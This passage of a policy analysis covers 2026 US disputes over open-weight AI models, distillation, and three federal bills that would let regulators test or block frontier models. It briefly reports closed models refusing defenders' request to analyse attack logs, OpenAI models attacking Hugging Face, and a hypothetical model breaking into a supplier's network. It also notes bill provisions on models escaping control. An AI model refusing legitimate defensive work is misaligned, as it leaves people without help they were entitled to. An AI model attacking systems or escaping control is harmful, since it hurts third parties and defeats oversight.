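The signatories argue that defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use. Their best example came from that same month, when Hugging Face tried to analyse the logs of the attack by OpenAI's models. Closed frontier models refused because of security concerns, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. Hugging Face then turned to open models it could run itself, including Z.ai's GLM-5.2, as the commentary *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) recounts.

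A closed developer could fix this problem by giving verified security teams a version that refuses less, but a company under attack may not have time to apply for one. The open models were useful because Hugging Face didn't need anyone's permission to use them.

The argument is much weaker for biology, which the signatories do not discuss. A security team can use a model to find a flaw in software and repair it within days. A country facing a new virus must develop, test and manufacture a vaccine, which takes much longer than releasing the virus, even if both sides have the same model.

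The signatories also say that open models are safer because many outsiders can examine them. Irregular, for example, ran its hacking tests on its own copy of Kimi K3. But flaws are harder to fix in open models than in open-source software. A programmer can find the faulty line in source code and publish a correction, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. Even if a safer version is released, a person who wants the dangerous ability will not install it.

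The signatories concede the main point against them, that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that after release "the weights are beyond the original developer's control". They still reject prohibition and favour "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". But if a developer cannot recall a model, any attacker could already have a copy by the time a government that waits for demonstrated harm acts. The signatories say that openness makes testing possible, but they don't say that anyone should have to test a model before publishing it.

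### Distillation

Finally, the signatories ask policymakers not to confuse distillation, a common technique, with theft, and to deal with "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" through targeted legal and commercial measures. This argument has little to do with open weights, and Willison called it the one surprising part of the letter.

The distinction is sensible, since companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. But the signatories do not say what makes distillation unlawful, which is what Moonshot and its accusers would have to argue about. A developer that queries a rival's model through thousands of false accounts is in a different position from one that uses published examples, and many cases will fall between the two.

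### What the signatories stood to gain

| Group | Examples among the signatories | Interest in open models |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and server makers | Nvidia, AMD, Dell | More models in use means more hardware sold |
| Cloud and hosting companies | Microsoft, Amazon, Together AI | They charge for running models that others made |
| Startups that build products | Replit, Perplexity | Lower fees and freedom to adapt models |
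| Investors | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | Lower costs for the companies they fund |
| Developers of open models | Mistral, Reflection, Arcee AI | The right to publish, but also Chinese competition |
| Developers of closed models | OpenAI, Google | Cheaper rivals, so mostly a threat |

Nvidia had the clearest interest. Forlini (2026) explains in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that closed developers are designing their own chips to depend less on Nvidia, while many smaller companies that run open models will keep buying from it. Nvidia had also invested about $800 million in Reflection, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). In August, news outlets reported that Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion.

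The position of open-model developers is harder to explain by self-interest alone, because Reflection and Arcee AI might have gained customers if the government had banned Chinese open models such as Kimi and Qwen. The two companies may have feared that such a ban would lead to rules for their own models.

OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend of 25 and 26 July, though both mostly sell closed models. On 23 July OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had told journalists that "having more models is a good thing", but he did not directly oppose a ban. Forlini suspects OpenAI was worried that officials would decide which models companies may offer. OpenAI had had to work closely with the government before launching GPT-5.6 Sol, soon after the government forced Anthropic's models offline. Signing was also easy because the letter doesn't commit signatories to publish anything.

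Google's motive is less clear because it sells both models and cloud computing. By August, Moonshot was in early talks with Google, Amazon and Microsoft about hosting K3 for a share of the revenue, so Google could earn money from a model that competes with its own.

### Why Anthropic did not sign

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the letter in a statement on 27 July. He wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weights models would not stop terrorists or hostile governments, because the ban would apply to few of them.

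Amodei agreed with the signatories about access and customer control, and with some of what they said about competition. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. Biology was his main example. Instead of a ban he proposed three measures:

- stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling;
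- deter industrial-scale distillation;
- require safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and exempt weaker ones, such as those from startups and universities.

Anthropic's critics answered that distillation is a standard part of AI development, and that the company was badly placed to complain after paying $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. The settlement is embarrassing, but it does not help a government decide what to do about distillation. Critics also pointed out that cheap models threaten Anthropic's business. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, finds the company's concerns about hacking credible but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies and will not stop sophisticated attackers.

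Anthropic's measures on chips and distillation would weaken its Chinese competitors. Anthropic would profit, and startups would have worse free models to build on, even without a ban. But Amodei opposed a ban, which Doshi had predicted would be "great for Anthropic", so commercial interest cannot explain his whole position.

Like SB 1047's release ban, mandatory testing could keep a developer from publishing an open model that proved dangerous. Blocking particular models is easier to defend than banning models by nationality. The weakness of Amodei's proposal is that Moonshot can publish from Beijing. Amodei admits that testing would have to be global and would need China's agreement. Without that agreement, the rule would mainly bind American open developers, the companies that both he and the signatories want to succeed.

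### How far open models trail closed ones

Chinese AI companies had narrowed the United States' lead from as much as five years to a few months, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). The gap depends heavily on the task. K3 was ahead on some coding tests, and Harvey says its adapted version of K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal work.

K3 was far behind the leading American models in the British and American governments' hacking tests, but open models were improving quickly. K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in the simulated network attack, while GLM-5.2, the best open model at hacking in June, reached step 11, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

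American open models trailed Chinese ones too. Nvidia's largest, Nemotron 3 Ultra, scored 47.7 on a general index, compared with 53.9 for Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6. According to Hugging Face, the largest and most capable open model came from a Chinese developer in almost every month of 2026.

Given these results, a ban in July would have done more harm than good. Startups would have lost models that were nearly as good as closed ones for ordinary work. The ban would have added little protection, because the models' hacking abilities were well below the frontier and attackers could have downloaded them anyway.

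### What the government did

The administration did not ban Chinese models. On 24 July, Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that the administration was defending open development while accusing Chinese companies of theft. Its unpublished framework for voluntary testing excluded open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). By mid-October, the administration had not put the Chinese developers on the Entity List over distillation.

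In October Anthropic reported that its own defences had cut the amount of reasoning text others could extract from its models by 90 to 99 percent. David Sacks, who had advised Trump on AI, suggested that such measures made government intervention less necessary. Zhou reports both statements and adds that the defences cost Anthropic revenue and may inconvenience legitimate users.

The Senate's defence bill would bar the Pentagon from using models from ten Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba, along with models substantially derived from theirs. The China FIREWALL Act, which two members of the House introduced on 1 October, would extend a similar ban to the whole federal government and to software that relies on the models. Neither had become law by mid-October. Under these bills, Harvey could still sell its K3-based model to law firms, but probably not to a federal agency.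 Startups that hope for government contracts might avoid Chinese models altogether so they don't have to maintain two products.

In November the Commerce Department introduced a rule that restricts chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under an American arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The rule is meant to stop China from using advanced American chips remotely (ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026)). Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to a scandal involving Huang, by then Nvidia's former chief executive.

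The signatories avoided the ban they feared, and Anthropic got some of the chip controls it wanted. It is hard to say how much the letters contributed, because the administration had already declined to blacklist DeepSeek in June for diplomatic reasons, and some of its advisers favoured open models.

### GitHub's request in California

GitHub had a much narrower objection to California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942), which deals with identifying AI-generated content. A proposed amendment, SB 1000, would require developers to revoke a user's licence if the user failed to meet certain obligations. GitHub joined Black Forest Labs, Hugging Face and Mozilla in asking the legislature to change this requirement, because open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable.

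Suppose a developer publishes an image model, a second company adapts it, and hundreds of others build on the adapted version. If the second company breaks the rules and the developer has to revoke its licence, the others may not know whether they can still use what they built. Revocation would also do little for transparency, since the model would stay on users' computers and the law already applies directly to companies that modify and deploy it. The coalition proposed the EU's approach, in which a developer meets its duty by describing good practice in the documentation.

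Ramaswamy and Perault call a duty to revoke licences "a de facto ban on open source". That is accurate for open source in the strict sense. A developer could still publish weights under a custom licence that allows revocation, so the duty would not ban open-weight models.

All four members of the coalition also signed the July letter. In California they objected to a specific clause and offered a replacement that would keep the law's purpose. It is unclear whether the legislature accepted the change. The July letter was more general, which is partly excusable because its signatories were responding to a ban that nobody had published, but it contained no proposal for how officials should handle an open model that turns out to be dangerous.

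## The federal bills of late 2026

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three bills that would let the government block a dangerous AI model. Representative Lori Trahan had revised her FRONTIER Act from July. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day.

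All three bills would put a new regulator inside the Commerce Department (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The department would then both promote and restrain American AI companies, and the same conflict already exists in India and South Korea.

### Who tests and who can block

| | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act draft | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 FLOP in the July version | Frontier models | The most advanced models |
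| Who tests | Independent organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent organisations |
| How the government can block a model | Emergency order from the Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary can stop a release that seems too dangerous | Developer needs approval before release |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

The MONITOR Act is a licensing law. The SAFE draft would go further by letting CAISI set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require a specified level of human oversight, according to provisions that Hashim and colleagues quote. CAISI could use these powers to forbid a company from fully automating its AI research.

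The SAFE draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Under the July version of FRONTIER, by contrast, developers who broke the rules would face fines enforced by the federal government or participating states.

Most of the SAFE draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, the evaluators would start work at the end of 2028. Some delay is unavoidable, because CAISI is small and would have to hire people who can test frontier models. But the Commerce Secretary's power to halt a model in an emergency would take effect almost immediately, so for more than a year the Secretary could use it without the evaluators best able to judge whether a halt was needed.

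### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

FRONTIER grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft from June. Its sponsors introduced the frontier safety part as a separate bill seven weeks later, a speed that surprised the writer of *Congress moves at tech pace*. In the July version, which Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out, a developer's duties depend on its size:

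1. A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. It must publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks, and tell the government about serious safety incidents.
2. A large developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It must publish and follow a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit.
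3. A very large developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. It must also hire a licensed evaluator for continuous assessment of its safety work.

The evaluator would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A private company would therefore make a largely political decision, although the government would license the evaluators and could write minimum requirements for safety frameworks.

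The emergency power would apply to all three tiers, so a small laboratory exempt from the audits could still receive an order to stop. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day.

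No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds. This limit would probably have prevented a directive like the June one against Anthropic, if officials had based it on such a risk.

The trade group NetChoice complained that the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" could endanger "entrepreneurs' trade secrets", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July version lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish, though evaluators would still see everything. The concern is legitimate for large companies, since an evaluator that works for several rivals could leak their secrets. It has little to do with entrepreneurs, because the audits apply only to companies that spend at least $1 billion.

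Startups lost more when Trahan dropped preemption. The July version would have overridden the core of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's S.B. 315, giving startup lobbies much of the single set of national rules they had campaigned for. Safety advocates disliked preemption more than any other part of the bill. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its preemption clause, which was broader than July's, would make it do more harm than good. Losing preemption would directly affect few startups, since the state laws already exempt them from the main duties.

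### Permission to publish weights

Open-source developers object that the SAFE draft would require permission to publish weights and make developers liable for versions that other people modify.

The first objection is largely correct. The SAFE draft requires government tests before a company deploys a model, even internally, and the Commerce Secretary can then block the release. Since nobody can recall published weights, the government's decision has to come before publication to have much effect. In practice, the draft's process may differ little from MONITOR's formal approval.

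Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. The Supreme Court required such protections for film censorship in 1965: a quick decision, prompt court review, and a burden of proof on the censor. FRONTIER's emergency orders come close to meeting these requirements. A licensing system would need similar deadlines, because otherwise an agency could block a model by never ruling on its application.

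The strength of the liability objection depends on the incident. The draft's focus on unintended actions fits the summer's attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. It fits less well when a criminal removes an open model's safeguards and uses the model to attack a hospital, because the criminal intended the attack. The difficult case is a startup that adapts an open model, connects it to email and payment systems, and finds that the model has broken into a supplier's network. Neither the startup nor the original developer intended the break-in, and the original developer had no way to detect it.

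A fair rule would make the startup responsible for how it adapted and deployed the model, and the original developer responsible for dangers that testing should have revealed. SB 1047 tried to divide responsibility in a similar way, using a very high compute threshold. The SAFE sponsors asked for comments when they published their outline in November, so open-source developers can propose something better.

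Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, argues that many proposals assume one company builds a product and controls what happens to it afterwards. In California, open-source developers have already pointed out such mistakes and won changes that kept the laws' safety goals. Slater warns that doing this takes legal and technical expertise, which volunteer projects often lack.

FRONTIER has the opposite problem for open models. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers help with weapons only if that help is "not otherwise publicly available". Once one developer has published a dangerous open model, the next could argue that its own equally capable model provides no help that isn't already public. This is the "boiling frog" problem of marginal risk. A regulator could answer that the definition refers to what was available before such models existed, but Congress should settle the question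 first.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, thought it would cover too many companies, while safety advocates thought its rules for those companies were too weak.

The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for an order to block a model. Independent evaluators would check the companies' models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. The companies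 could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, makes four main criticisms:

- Evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits.
- The court would decide "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the draft did not mention the harm of leaving it available.
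- The draft would override state laws on frontier models and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.
- Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

The first and last criticisms are the most serious. An evaluator that needs no licence and wants repeat business has a strong incentive to be lenient, and FRONTIER's licences would give a regulator some control over this. Fixed rules are also a poor choice for a technology that its developers expect to change quickly.

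Calvin's complaint about the court is weaker than it sounds, because Commerce would already have to prove the danger. Anthropic also had good reason to want a judge involved after the government took two of its models offline based on a brief letter. But a court case takes time, and a developer of an open model might publish the weights before the case ended. A temporary order with quick review, as in FRONTIER, protects companies from arbitrary decisions without making the public wait.

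Hashim also liked some parts, including security requirements stronger than FRONTIER's and provisions on failed containment and automated AI research. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, admitted that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other criticisms.

### The dispute over 10^25 FLOP

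The draft treats a model as frontier above 10^25 FLOP, which is a tenth of FRONTIER's threshold and equal to the EU's upper threshold. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks wrote that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

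The number of models known to be above this line grew from one at the end of 2023 to between eighteen and about thirty in May 2026, depending on which account of Epoch AI's tracking is right. The number doubled about every seven months on the lower figure and about every six on the higher. If that continued, there would be roughly 200 to 500 by mid-2028. This probably overstates the trend, because missing even one model in the 2023 count would make growth look much faster than it was.

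These are counts of models, and companies such as OpenAI and Google have each trained several. So the number of developers above the threshold is well below eighteen or thirty, and it should grow more slowly than the number of models.

Whether ordinary startups join them depends on how much they spend on compute. 10^25 FLOP costs about $11.3 million in chip time, on the assumptions used earlier for SB 1047. The table shows when smaller budgets would buy that much compute if the price fell steadily.

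| Budget for one training run | Share of 10^25 FLOP it buys now | Years to reach it if prices halve every two years | Years if prices halve every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 4% | 9 | 4.5 |
| $3 million | 27% | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| $11.3 million | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Sacks is right that a fixed threshold would cover well-funded startups that train their own models, some within two to four years. But "most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration, because most startups adapt other people's models or pay to use them. Adapting a model with a trillion parameters on a billion tokens takes 0.06 percent of 10^25 FLOP.

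The definition of training could bring more startups under the bill than falling prices would. In the July version of FRONTIER, a model's total training compute includes its original training and any later "substantial modification". A startup that substantially modified an open model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP might count as having trained a frontier model, even if its own training run was tiny. The bill leaves the regulator to define "substantial". If the regulator set a low threshold, the startup would have to publish a report and disclose incidents, but it would not face audits unless it also met the revenue and spending tests.

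### Fixed, rising and revenue-based thresholds

Sacks opened his post by asking whether 10^25 FLOP is still the frontier. By 2026 it no longer was, since the largest models used at least ten times as much. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon does not become safer when a competitor trains a bigger one, and better training methods may even let developers reach that ability with less compute. This is the best argument for a fixed compute threshold, though it assumes that regulators set the threshold at the right level.

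FRONTIER would let the regulator raise the bill's compute, revenue and spending thresholds as the industry grows, which addresses the concern about startups. The July summary does not give the regulator the power to lower them, so Congress would have to act again if smaller models became dangerous.

The examples below compare Anthropic's threshold with FRONTIER's tiers and with SB 53, which relies on revenue. The first column is based on the assumption that compute alone determines who is covered.

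| Company | Fixed line at 10^25 FLOP | FRONTIER, July version | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains small models, $20 million revenue | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, $30 million revenue | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| Trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, spent $3 billion, no revenue | Covered | Lightest tier | Lighter duties |
| Trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, spent $15 billion, $8 billion revenue | Covered | All duties | Full duties |

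Sacks wants to protect companies like the second, and a rising or revenue-based threshold would do that. Any revenue test would miss the third. FRONTIER also has a spending test, but its audits apply only to companies that meet both thresholds. Congress could fix this by applying the audits to companies with either high revenue or high spending. A ten-person startup would still be exempt, because it has neither.

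### Exemptions and a safe harbour

Exempting small developers has wider support than any other accommodation. Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor of the July bill, said "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Andreessen Horowitz recommends revenue tests, and in July Anthropic's chief executive proposed exempting weaker models.

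Safety groups have not insisted on covering small companies either. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allies including Encode and the Future of Life Institute sent senators their minimum demands: binding standards written by the government, mandatory independent audits and the preservation of stronger state laws. They asked for the standards to apply to "advanced AI". FRONTIER now meets the third demand but fails the first, because it has no binding federal safety standards.

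The most developed proposal for open weights is the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026). The leading companies want Congress to give them a safe harbour from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats such as distillation without being accused of collusion. The think tank would grant the safe harbour but require companies that use it to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation.

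Startups would gain a reliable supply of American models, and evaluation would come before publication. The leading companies have asked for the safe harbour but are less likely to welcome the condition. They keep even their older models closed partly because they fear distillation, and publishing the weights would give competitors even more access. A fixed schedule could also put pressure on evaluators to pass models, since a failed test would make a company break its promise.

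The Manhattan Institute calls irregular American releases a chief reason that developers choose Chinese models, but also says these models win "largely on price". A release schedule would help with price only if the American models were good enough for hosting companies to compete over them. The proposal also wouldn't reduce the liability that open-source developers fear from the SAFE draft, because it protects companies from antitrust cases, not from lawsuits by people their models harm. Ball's plan would protect developers from some lawsuits if they accept private oversight. This is closer to what open-source developers need, but a victim would reasonably ask why developers who cannot provide some of the usual safeguards deserve that protection.

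### Where the bills stand

None of the three bills had become law by 4 December 2026.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Trahan, a Democrat | Introduced in July as H.R. 9925 with Republican support, since revised |
| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs and Beyer, Democrats; Maloy, a Republican | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff, a Democrat | Introduced on 3 December |

Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the July version of FRONTIER with Trahan, has not joined the revised one, though Trahan says they are still talking. In August another co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, pressed for a September committee session on the bill and wanted to add rules on containing models, according to Kelley (2026) in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, as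 Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a separate bill that could include a duty of care for developers, a power to block unsafe models and preemption of state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). They had published no text and still disagreed about who should run the tests. Their bill could bring back the national rulebook that startups lost when Trahan revised FRONTIER.

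The White House's AI task force, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, so the evaluators that FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on may have customers before either bill passes.

Democrats take control of Congress in January, which should help the bills' mostly Democratic sponsors. But unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends that month, so the sponsors will have to introduce them again. The bills will also need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto, and Maloy is so far the only Republican sponsoring any of the three.
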